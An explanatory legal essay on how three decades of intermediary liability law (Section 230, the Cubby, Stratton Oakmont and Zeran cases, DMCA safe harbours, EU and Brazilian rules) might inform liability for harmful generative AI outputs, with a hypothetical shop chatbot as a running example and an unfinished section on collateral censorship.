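# What three decades of intermediary liability law suggest about liability for harmful AI outputs

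## What is intermediary liability, and who stands behind an AI output?

Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a service for material that someone else supplied. The service may simply carry the material, as a telephone company carries a call, or it may store, rank or display it, as a social network does. Whoever wrote the material is ordinarily responsible for it. Long before the internet, judges had to decide whether intermediaries such as newsstands and telegraph companies were responsible too. Since the 1990s, statutes in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have limited the liability of online services. The best known is Section 230, a US provision from 1996 that bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of another's information.

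Generative AI has reopened the question. Chatbots and similar systems compose new text and images on request, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of US adults said they used AI chatbots by June 2026. When such a system defames somebody or gives dangerous advice, no person chose the words, though several companies and people helped produce them. Judges and lawmakers can draw on three decades of experience with platforms, but most of it comes from disputes in which a person wrote the offending material.

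### Speaker, publisher, distributor, carrier

The older rules developed largely in defamation law, which gives people a remedy for false statements that harm their reputation. Judges classified defendants mainly by how much control each had over the words.

The speaker is the person who makes the statement, such as a neighbour who tells the street that a local builder is a thief. In the United States, a private person who sues the speaker must show negligence, meaning that the speaker failed to check the statement as a reasonable person would have (Sharp-Wasserman, 2018, *Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act and the Common Law*). A publisher, such as a newspaper that prints a contributor's article, faces the same standard. The newspaper cannot escape liability by blaming the contributor, because the common law treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement like the person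 who first made it. The California Supreme Court observed in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* that a publisher may be liable even if nobody had warned it that the statement was defamatory.

A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable for a libel (a defamatory statement in writing) only if it knew or had reason to know of it, and it has no duty to search its stock for libels. Sharp-Wasserman reported in 2018 that nobody had ever won a suit against a bookseller for an author's libel. The reason for protecting distributors is clearest in *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. A bookseller under that threat would sell only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. Lawyers call it collateral censorship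 when an intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for it.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc*, Judge Leisure (1991) applied the bookshop rule to an online service. CompuServe's subscribers could read Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which its publisher loaded straight into CompuServe's computers. A would-be competitor to Rumorville sued over several statements in the newsletter, including one that called the competitor's product a "new start-up scam". CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before subscribers could read it, and Leisure found that it had no more editorial control than a public library or a newsstand. The competitor lost because it offered no specific facts to show that CompuServe knew or should have known of the statements.

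Mere carriers have the strongest protection from liability. In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), the broadcaster Donald Jackson had leased telephone equipment and urged radio listeners to dial two numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Anderson complained to the telephone company. An area manager listened to the recording and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but the messages continued. The New York Court of Appeals still ruled for the company. In a concurring opinion, Judge Gabrielli compared the company to a firm that leases out a typewriter or a photocopier. He wrote that nobody would hold such a firm liable for a libel produced on its machine, even if it had notice.

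Notice, such as a complaint, can therefore change the bookshop's legal position but not the telephone company's.

The same court later extended the carrier's protection to email. Judge Rosenblatt (1999) wrote in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* that an internet provider that transmits a message is "merely a conduit". He was more cautious about the provider's public bulletin boards, whose operators can know more about what appears on them, and noted that some boards could resemble a newspaper's editorial page. He held that Prodigy had not published the board messages in that case and declined to speculate about others. A company's role thus depends on what it does with each piece of material, and one company can have different roles in different parts of its business.

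### The basic terms of tort law

Defamation is one kind of tort. A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm for which the law offers a remedy, usually money. The AI cases also involve more general torts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines most of the terms needed to understand these cases.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. The duty does not depend on a contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, but its duties are narrower for harm to reputation or emotions.

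*Causation* requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and that the link between them was direct enough to justify liability. The second requirement typically means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury.

*Strict liability* applies no matter how careful the defendant was. The prominent example is product liability, under which a business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes. The injured person does not have to prove that the business was careless.

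A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law, separates design defects from manufacturing defects and from inadequate instructions or warnings. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. This test comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent, which critics have objected to. An older test asks whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect.

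*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim bears 1 per cent of the fault, a wealthy defendant 1 per cent and a poorer defendant 98 per cent. If each defendant owes only its own share, the wealthy one pays $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from it. Some US states compromise by imposing full liability only on a defendant whose share of fault passes a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 per cent. According to the magazine Canadian Lawyer, the reason for Ontario's version of the rule is that the wrongdoers should bear the risk that one of them is insolvent or impossible to find. A defendant who pays more than its share can then seek contributions from the others.

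The victim's own carelessness usually reduces the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, but under the stricter doctrine of contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars recovery.

### Why victims sue the intermediary

In *Lunney*, an unknown person opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout, posted two vulgar messages and emailed a threat to a scoutmaster. Lunney at first sued the impostor as "John Doe", the name US lawyers give to an unidentified defendant, but later dropped that claim, leaving Prodigy as the only defendant. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson describes a similar case, in which an unidentified person posted defamatory messages and Kenneth Zeran sued the service for taking too long to remove them.

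Even when a victim can identify and find the speaker, the speaker may have no money or insurance to pay a judgment. The intermediary usually has both. It may also be able to stop the harm, which matters more to some victims than damages. Bishop Anderson knew who had recorded the accusations against him, and he went to the telephone company while the recordings were still playing.

None of this shows that the intermediary did anything wrong. Lunney argued that Prodigy should have verified the identity of people who opened accounts. Rosenblatt refused to impose that duty because it would have made the company liable to countless victims for the acts of countless wrongdoers. There is a separate economic argument for holding liable whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, but the judges in these cases mainly asked what the company had done and what it knew.

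### The chain behind an AI output

Someone harmed by an AI output cannot sue the AI system, which is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They have to sue a company or an individual, and there are usually several candidates. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry group BSA, describes a common arrangement in which one company develops a model, a second builds it into an application and a third uses the application in its business. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further. Liability questions often require distinguishing only between the developer, who trains the model or builds the system, and the deployer, who offers or uses it in its own service. The user writes the prompts, and the injured party may be the user or someone outside the arrangement.

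A furniture shop might run an assistant on its website, built on an AI laboratory's model. A customer asks about tradespeople who could fit shelves, and the assistant falsely says that a named contractor has a conviction for fraud. Another customer asks how to get a stain out of a table. The assistant recommends mixing two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer.

| Actor | In the example | What the actor controls |
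|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory | The training data and methods, the model's safeguards, the tests before release |
| Deployer | The furniture shop | The system instructions (standing text that the model receives along with each customer's question), the warnings on the page, the decision to offer an assistant at all |
| User | Either customer | The prompt, and whether to rely on the answer or repeat it |
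| Injured third party | The contractor | Nothing before the harm; afterwards, whether to complain |

The laboratory that develops the model does the first and technically largest part of the work. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers train general-purpose models on enormous data sets, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve them with reinforcement learning and further training on specialised data. The laboratory also builds most of the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. But it does not know what the shop's customers will ask, and the shop, which knows them much better, cannot see how the laboratory trained the model. The laboratory might have prevented the second injury by training the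 model to warn about dangerous mixtures, and the shop might have prevented it by confining the assistant to questions about delivery and stock.

Often neither company knows enough to see the danger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for each company's limited view beyond its own contractual partners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may withhold knowledge of a risk for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' work is combined. For instance, the shop might instruct the assistant always to give a definite answer, which could be harmless with one model but lead another to invent criminal records. The contractor would then have to prove that at least one of the two companies breached a duty, without ever having seen their records. The *International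 AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that victims in general may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially since full information about how companies manage risk is not public.

Nguyen and colleagues regard the split of liability between developer and deployer as mostly a matter of contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can bargain over who bears which risk. That seems right for two large technology companies, but less convincing for a furniture shop that accepts a laboratory's standard terms. An agreement between developer and deployer also doesn't settle what they owe the contractor, who didn't sign it.

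Their experiment also suggests that the missing author can cost victims money. They asked 199 US participants to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI and to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent of participants put some of the blame on the system. The researchers then told them that a system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation. The participants were answering an online survey, whereas a real jury deliberates. Still, fault that moves to the victim can reduce the award, and a share that moves to a user without money may be impossible to collect.

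The rules on sharing liability could matter as much as the finding of fault. Suppose the injured customer's loss is $100,000, and a jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the customer, 60 per cent to the shop and 30 per cent to the laboratory. If the shop is bankrupt and each defendant owes only its own share, the customer collects $30,000. Under full joint and several liability, the laboratory owes $90,000.

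The shop's two accidents also belong to different areas of law, since one damaged the contractor's reputation and the other physically injured the customer. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, and The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that they will cover only physical harm, leaving defamation to a separate project.

The older roles fit this chain badly. The shop displays the assistant's words on its own website, as a newspaper prints an article, but has no more chance to read them first than CompuServe had with Rumorville. Like a telephone company, the laboratory takes no part in the conversation, but unlike Judge Gabrielli's typewriter, the model it trained composed the accusation. The customer wrote the prompt but only asked a question. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises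 work by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, who map competing ways to attribute an AI output to the tool, the user or the developer. Each divides liability differently and serves different values, so a technical description of the system will not settle the choice.

CompuServe, too, stood in a chain of contracts. It had hired one company to manage its journalism forum, and that company had a contract with the newsletter's publisher, who accepted "total responsibility for the contents". When Judge Leisure released CompuServe, the competitor still had a claim against the publisher, whom it had also sued. If a court released both the shop and the laboratory because neither knew of the false statement, the contractor would have nobody left to sue except the customer who had asked about shelves. But a rule that made both companies liable for every false sentence might lead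 them to block much accurate and useful information, just as the Los Angeles ordinance threatened to empty the bookshops. Which parts of the experience with platforms carry over to this chain?

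## How did online platforms get their legal shields?

Judge Leisure's 1991 ruling for CompuServe favored online services that did not control what their users posted. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the ruling might become a model for other courts. He argued that if users could post freely, nobody would expect a service to read every message before it appeared. He added that "this excludes Prodigy", a CompuServe competitor that screened its users' messages and soon lost a court case because of this.

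### The Prodigy ruling

In October 1994 an unidentified user of Money Talk, Prodigy's financial bulletin board, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud. They sued Prodigy for libel. The parties disputed whether Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, or a distributor, like a bookshop.

Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, decided that Prodigy was a publisher. Prodigy had marketed itself as a family-oriented service and likened itself to a newspaper. It had content guidelines, software that checked every message for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages for reasons as minor as bad taste. Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review. Ain agreed that the law should generally treat bulletin boards like bookshops and libraries, but held that Prodigy's "conscious choice,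 to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to greater liability.

The two rulings had a perverse result. Suppose two services carry the same libel and neither knows about it. One never looks at its boards, while the other deletes obscene messages every day but missed this one. Only the service that moderated would have to defend itself as a publisher. Ain considered the objection that services would stop moderating. He replied that it wrongly assumed the market would not compensate a service for the extra risk of moderating, but his reply was a guess about a very young industry.

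A service that did not moderate its boards also took a legal risk. The free-speech group FIRE points out that even CompuServe could have faced liability for any material that someone had complained about.

Ain's decision had little formal weight because it came from a trial court and settled only that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial would still have to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. According to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit before trial that October, after Prodigy agreed to express regret. The firm also promised not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. Porush later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a more cautious service might have deleted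 a useful warning.

### Section 230, clause by clause

Congress was already working on the Communications Decency Act to protect children from indecent material online. The Senate's version relied on criminal penalties. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, preferred to rely on parents and online services. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes their speeches of August 1995. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" and wanted to protect "computer Good Samaritans" who screened out offensive material. He also wanted to keep the federal government from regulating online content with "an army of bureaucrats".

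The negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills wrote that one specific purpose of Cox and Wyden's amendment was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. The amendment became law in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down two of the Act's indecency provisions the following year but left the amendment in place.

The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* does more than its title describes. Its most important clause, (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

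According to the Congressional Research Service, judges ask whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else provided the information. The clause protects the defendant only if all three are true. Defendants usually meet the first condition because the definition of an interactive computer service covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Judges have applied it to Google, Facebook and Craigslist, as well as broadband companies, libraries and employers.

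Most disputes concern the other two questions. An *information content provider* is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The user who writes a post clearly qualifies. A service that helped to develop the post may qualify too, and it then has no protection for that material. Protection can differ from item to item, so a newspaper has it for a reader's letter on its website but not for its own article on the same page. Congress did not define "development", which leaves room for argument about any service that does more than display what it receives, including one whose AI model writes the text.

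Clause (c)(2) addresses the Prodigy ruling more directly. A service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The clause also covers companies that supply filtering tools, such as parental controls. Services often don't need (c)(2), because many courts treat removing a post as a publisher's decision and apply (c)(1), which has no good-faith requirement.

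Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 does not affect. Federal prosecutors can still charge a service with a federal crime, and a copyright owner can still sue it for infringement. Courts disagree about whether the exception for intellectual property includes state laws, such as those that let people control the commercial use of their image. Communications privacy laws are also exempt. Otherwise, state law applies only if it is consistent with Section 230. This limit is important because defamation and negligence are mainly matters of state law.

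### *Zeran* and the missing bookshop rule

The text left one large question open. Could an online service still be liable, like a bookshop, for a libel it knew about?

Kenneth Zeran's case against America Online (AOL) tested this. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call Zeran's home number in Seattle and ask for "Ken". Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, and he could not change the number because he ran his business from home. AOL promised to remove the message, but similar ones followed. By the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

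Zeran argued that Congress had abolished only a service's liability as a publisher. He said AOL was a distributor and had known about the messages because he had phoned repeatedly to complain. Chief Judge Wilkinson disagreed. He reasoned that only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation, so distributor liability is a type of publisher liability. Once a complaint arrives, the service has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message, and these are a publisher's decisions.

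He also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purposes of the statute. AOL would have to investigate each complaint quickly and judge whether the message was defamatory. Since it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, it would naturally delete any message that drew a complaint. Anybody who disliked another person's speech could then get it removed just by complaining. A service that searched its own boards for offensive material would also learn of more libels and so increase its liability, which would bring back the Prodigy problem in another form.

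Wilkinson stressed that the person who posted the messages would remain accountable. That was little help to Zeran, who did not know who had posted them. He separately sued an Oklahoma City radio station whose announcer had read out the first advertisement, and lost that case too.

Other appeals courts largely adopted Wilkinson's reading. The best-known criticism is a statement Justice Thomas issued when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC* (Thomas, 2020). He relied mainly on the Act's wording. Another section punished anyone who knowingly showed children obscene material, even if someone else had made it. Congress had therefore expressly imposed a form of distributor liability, and he thought it would be odd for the same Act to silently abolish distributor liability elsewhere. He also argued that the Prodigy ruling had used "publisher"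 and "distributor" as separate terms, and that Congress mentioned only publishers a year later. Finally, Congress wrote in (c)(2) that no service "shall be held liable", and it could have used that broader phrase in (c)(1) too.

The drafting history also gives Thomas some support. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cox had spoken approvingly of the CompuServe ruling. Under that ruling, a service could be liable for content it knew about. According to FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage screening.

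Thomas himself acknowledged, however, that a leading treatise on torts calls distributors "secondary publishers", which is close to Wilkinson's usage. The free-speech purpose also has a basis in the statute, whose findings praise the internet as a forum for diverse political discourse. The legal scholar Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, called Thomas's statement "substantively wrong". Thomas seems to have the better argument on the wording alone. But Wilkinson's prediction about how services would respond to complaints does not depend on the wording, and it would matter just as much to a legislature writing a new rule.

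The Supreme Court has not settled the question. It took up a case about Section 230 in 2023 but decided it on other grounds. The following year it declined to hear another, *Doe v. Snap, Inc.*, over a dissent by Justice Thomas that Justice Gorsuch joined (Thomas, 2024).

Lower courts have begun to limit the procedural value of the shield. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not make a service immune from being sued. In *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Beadon, Mike Masnick criticises the ruling and argues that the statute's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. A defendant that is immune from suit can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, whereas one that only has a defence may first have to go through an expensive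 trial, even if it eventually wins.

### Shields with conditions

Since *Zeran*, courts have read Section 230 as an immunity that applies even if the service knew of the unlawful material. Other statutes offer a *safe harbour*, which protects a service only while it meets certain conditions.

Less than a year after *Zeran*, Congress adopted for copyright the kind of notice system that Wilkinson had thought unworkable for defamation. Section 512 of the US copyright act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects services that carry, cache, host or link to infringing material. To qualify, a host such as a video site must not know of the infringement or of facts that make it obvious, and it must not profit directly from infringement it can control. It also needs a registered agent to receive complaints and a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but it has no general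 duty to monitor what users upload.

The procedure, known as *notice and takedown*, begins when a copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user, who may send a counter-notice stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. Unless the owner then goes to court, the host must put the material back after 10 to 14 business days. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for the resulting losses.

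These rules partly address Wilkinson's concerns. A false notice can cost its sender money, and the user has a way to get lawful material restored. Copyright may also suit such a system better than defamation does. A film studio usually knows whether it owns a film, but a host that receives a complaint about an accusation often cannot find out whether the accusation is true.

A safe harbour is useful only to a service that would otherwise be liable. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) covers a ruling on that underlying liability. A lower court had held the broadband provider Cox liable for its customers' file sharing, and Cox argued that copyright law did not allow such secondary liability. As the headline suggests, Techdirt regarded the outcome as a victory for internet services. Services that face less liability under copyright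 law itself have less incentive to meet the conditions in section 512.

The European Union chose a single set of conditions for almost every kind of unlawful material, including defamation, though national law determines what counts as defamation. Under its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything, although courts can order it to end or prevent a particular infringement.

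The Directive did not prescribe what a complaint had to contain or give the user a right to reply. It also left Europe with a version of the Prodigy problem. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its safe harbour by playing an "active role", for example by helping sellers promote their offers. Some services feared that moderation would count as an active role too.

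The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the Directive's safe harbours and addresses both gaps. A host does not lose protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material in good faith. A host must accept complaints electronically, decide on them carefully and without undue delay, and tell the user why if it removes a post. All but the smallest platforms must also offer an internal appeal and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement.

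Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Each year they must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. These duties are separate from the safe harbour, so a platform might not be liable to the victim of a particular post and still pay a fine because its complaints system is inadequate.

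Platforms can also be liable under European data-protection law despite the safe harbour. In *Russmedia* (2025), a false advertisement on an online marketplace presented a woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but the Court of Justice held that the marketplace could not use the Directive's shield to avoid its data-protection duties.

### Narrower shields since 2018

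Lawmakers and judges have since cut back several of these protections, usually for one type of harm at a time.

In the United States, pressure to narrow Section 230 came first from sex-trafficking cases. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims by young women who said traffickers had advertised them on Backpage, a classified-advertising site, when they were minors. Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. In the act, Congress declared that Section 230 "was never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution.

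FOSTA lets victims sue a service whose own conduct violates the federal trafficking statute, and lets state prosecutors bring charges for equivalent conduct. It also created a new federal crime of running an online service with intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person. Its exception to Section 230 applied even to conduct before 2018. Congress kept the protection for good-faith removal, so a service does not lose it by deleting suspicious advertisements. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* describes a bipartisan Senate bill, S. 1829, that would similarly let victims sue services that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material.

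The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, instead imposes a duty to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host user material have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty, and victims get no new right to sue the platform. The Act protects platforms that remove images in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful, but it does not give the person who posted them the counter-notice available under section 512. Platforms therefore have a stronger incentive to remove lawful material, which was Wilkinson's worry, than they do under copyright law, though the Act covers a much narrower category of material than defamation law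 does.

Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the *Marco Civil da Internet*, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court, by eight votes to three, held this rule partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights. Until the Brazilian Congress passes a new law, a platform can be liable for most unlawful posts if it fails to remove them after a private complaint. The court presumes liability for illegal material in paid advertisements or spread by networks of bots. For specified very serious offences, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, platforms must act without waiting for a complaint and are liable for systemic failures. The judges kept the court-order rule for offences against a person's honour, including defamation.

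### One false post under each regime

Suppose a user of a home-improvement forum writes that a local contractor was convicted of fraud. The claim is false, and the contractor emails the forum asking it to remove the post.

| Regime | Does the complaint oblige the forum to act? | If the forum leaves the post up |
|---|---|---|
| US common law before 1996 | Yes in effect, once the forum knows or has reason to know of the libel. A forum that moderates like Prodigy is at risk even without a complaint | The contractor can sue the forum |
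| Section 230 | No | The contractor can sue only the user |
| Section 512, FOSTA, Take It Down Act | No, because the post involves no copyright infringement, trafficking or intimate image | Section 230 still protects the forum |
| E-Commerce Directive | Yes, if the complaint makes the illegality apparent | The forum loses its safe harbour, and national defamation law applies |
| Digital Services Act | It must process any adequate complaint, and remove the post if the illegality is clear | As under the Directive, with a possible fine for mishandling the complaint |
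| Brazil after June 2025 | No, until a court orders removal | The forum is liable if it disobeys the order |

In the United States, even winning a lawsuit against the user may not get the post removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment against a reviewer and an order requiring the review site Yelp to delete the reviews. The California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from the order. If the post about the contractor included a photograph he had taken, he could use section 512 to have the photograph removed, but the accusation could stay.

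In Europe, the outcome depends largely on what evidence the contractor sends. Under the Digital Services Act, a complaint gives a host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The forum cannot tell from a bare denial whether the contractor has a conviction, but an official certificate showing no criminal record would make his case much stronger. If the forum removes the post, it must explain the decision to the user, who might reply that the certificate belongs to someone else with the same name. If the forum keeps the post, it must tell the contractor how he can challenge that decision.

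The Brazilian contractor has to go to court first, but a judgment helps him more than it would in California. Once a court has found the accusation unlawful, other platforms must remove identical copies when he notifies them, without a new order for each one. He may also have a stronger claim from the start if the user paid the forum to promote the post, because the presumption of liability for paid content could then apply.

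## What effects have the shields had?

Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected Zeran's claim partly because he predicted that services would delete lawful posts if they could be held liable after a complaint. Scholars who support Section 230 have since credited it with the growth of the American internet industry, while its critics have blamed it for much of the abuse people suffer online.

These claims are hard to test because Section 230 took effect throughout the United States at once, in February 1996, so there is no state without it to use as a comparison. Comparing the years before and after doesn't help much, because most of the services that now depend on the shield, including Facebook and YouTube, did not yet exist. Other countries had different rules, but also different markets, languages and investors. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) points out that legislatures also tend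 to change intellectual property law alongside other reforms or in response to economic shifts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. The existing measurements therefore come from narrower events, such as a copyright ruling that surprised investors and a German law that fined platforms for leaving hateful posts up.

### Investment in new services

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, the legal scholar Anupam Chander (2014) argued that so few of the world's leading internet companies came from Europe or Asia because those regions kept stricter laws, while American legislators and judges deliberately lowered the legal risks of running an internet business in the 1990s through Section 230, the copyright safe harbour and weak privacy rules. In his view, the usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success, such as good universities, plentiful venture capital and California's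 ban on non-compete agreements, may explain why it outgrew Boston but not why Europe and Asia produced so few leading internet companies.

He illustrated the mechanism with an imaginary meeting at a venture capital firm in about 2005. A start-up that lets people share text, photos and videos has millions of users, but it is losing money and needs a large investment to survive. If the start-up could be liable for everything its users share, the investors might lose a hundred million dollars to damages and legal fees. A court might also order it to monitor its users, at a cost greater than its revenue. Investors who expect this will not fund the company, so the law can stop a service from growing even if nobody sues it.

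Chander also cited the magazine *Soldier of Fortune*, which lost a case in 1992 over an advertisement that had led to a contract killing, and owed millions of dollars. If an online newspaper had carried the same advertisement, it could have relied on Section 230. Chander's other example was Google and Yahoo, which kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal.

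Jeff Kosseff made a similar case for Section 230 alone in his 2019 book *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. He argued that sites built on public contributions, such as Wikipedia and Yelp, could not operate as they do if they had to defend each contribution in court.

The mechanism is believable, and the Japanese example suggests that at least two companies changed their plans because of the law. However, that example concerns copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Chander also compares whole countries, and he acknowledged that a law that works in one may fail in another with a different culture and economy. The United States had a huge market with one main language and far more venture capital than its rivals. China fits the theory poorly, because Tencent and ByteDance became two of the world's largest internet companies even though the government holds platforms responsible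 for what users post. But they faced little foreign competition at home. Google helped fund Chander's research, and he conceded that the innovation also harmed the public.

Lerner and Rafert came closer to measuring the effect by studying a dispute over a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision announced in 2006. Customers would choose what to record, but the recordings would be stored on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement and won in March 2007. In August 2008 the federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision and held that Cablevision's system did not directly infringe their copyrights.

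The ruling mattered to any cloud company whose customers might store copyrighted files on its machines. Investors had reason to worry about such companies because record companies had sued the investors behind the file-sharing service Napster, who eventually settled for a total that one estimate put at more than $100 million.

Lerner and Rafert used a method called *difference in differences*. They subtracted the change in investment in the European Union, where the ruling had no force, from the change in American investment after the ruling. The difference is their estimate of the ruling's effect, provided that investment in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their data covered venture investments in 243 cloud companies.

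| Average venture investment in cloud companies, per quarter | Early 2006 to mid-2008 | Mid-2008 to end of 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +$53.7 million |
| European Union | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +$1.9 million |

Simple subtraction gives about $52 million a quarter, or roughly $520 million over the ten quarters after the ruling. But venture investment swings sharply with the economy, and the financial crisis became acute only weeks after the ruling. Lerner and Rafert therefore looked mainly at cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology. That share rose by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU, which they converted into about $730 million of additional investment. Other versions of the calculation gave up to $1.3 billion. In the original version of the study, Lerner suggested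 that the additional investment might equal $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary corporate research, based on earlier work in which a dollar of venture capital led to three or four times as much patenting as a dollar of corporate research.

Several checks support the result. American internet companies in general did not see the same relative increase, so the effect does not simply reflect a boom in American technology. The effect was clear for companies that rent out storage and computing power, but not for those that sell ready-made software and rarely hold customers' copyrighted files. The share prices of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses also rose by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent more than expected over the two days around the ruling.

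The European comparison rests on little data, though. Lerner and Rafert put a typical first round of venture funding at $6 million to $13 million, so one ordinary deal could double the EU's total for a quarter. They also reported that court rulings against online video recorders reduced investment in France and Germany relative to the rest of the EU. But their data contain no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before those rulings, so the reported reduction means that the two countries failed to keep up with growth elsewhere. A technology industry association helped fund the study. Lerner and Rafert cautioned that they had not measured investment by large corporations or the effect on film and television production.

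The result is also hard to apply to Section 230 because the *Cablevision* judges decided what counts as infringement and did not create or extend a shield. The study is reasonable evidence that investors put more money into a business when its legal risk falls. But it doesn't compare an immunity with a safe harbour, so a legislature can't learn from it whether investors would have been almost as willing to invest under a shield that had conditions.

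### Collateral censorship

Lawful speech is vulnerable to collateral censorship because an intermediary has much less to gain from a post than its author does. Suppose a post earns a website one cent in advertising, and after a complaint the website's lawyer sees a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 legal bill. Keeping the post then has an expected cost of $500, so the website will delete it even if the lawyer is almost sure the post is true.

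In general, a website that cares only about money keeps a post if

*b > p × L*

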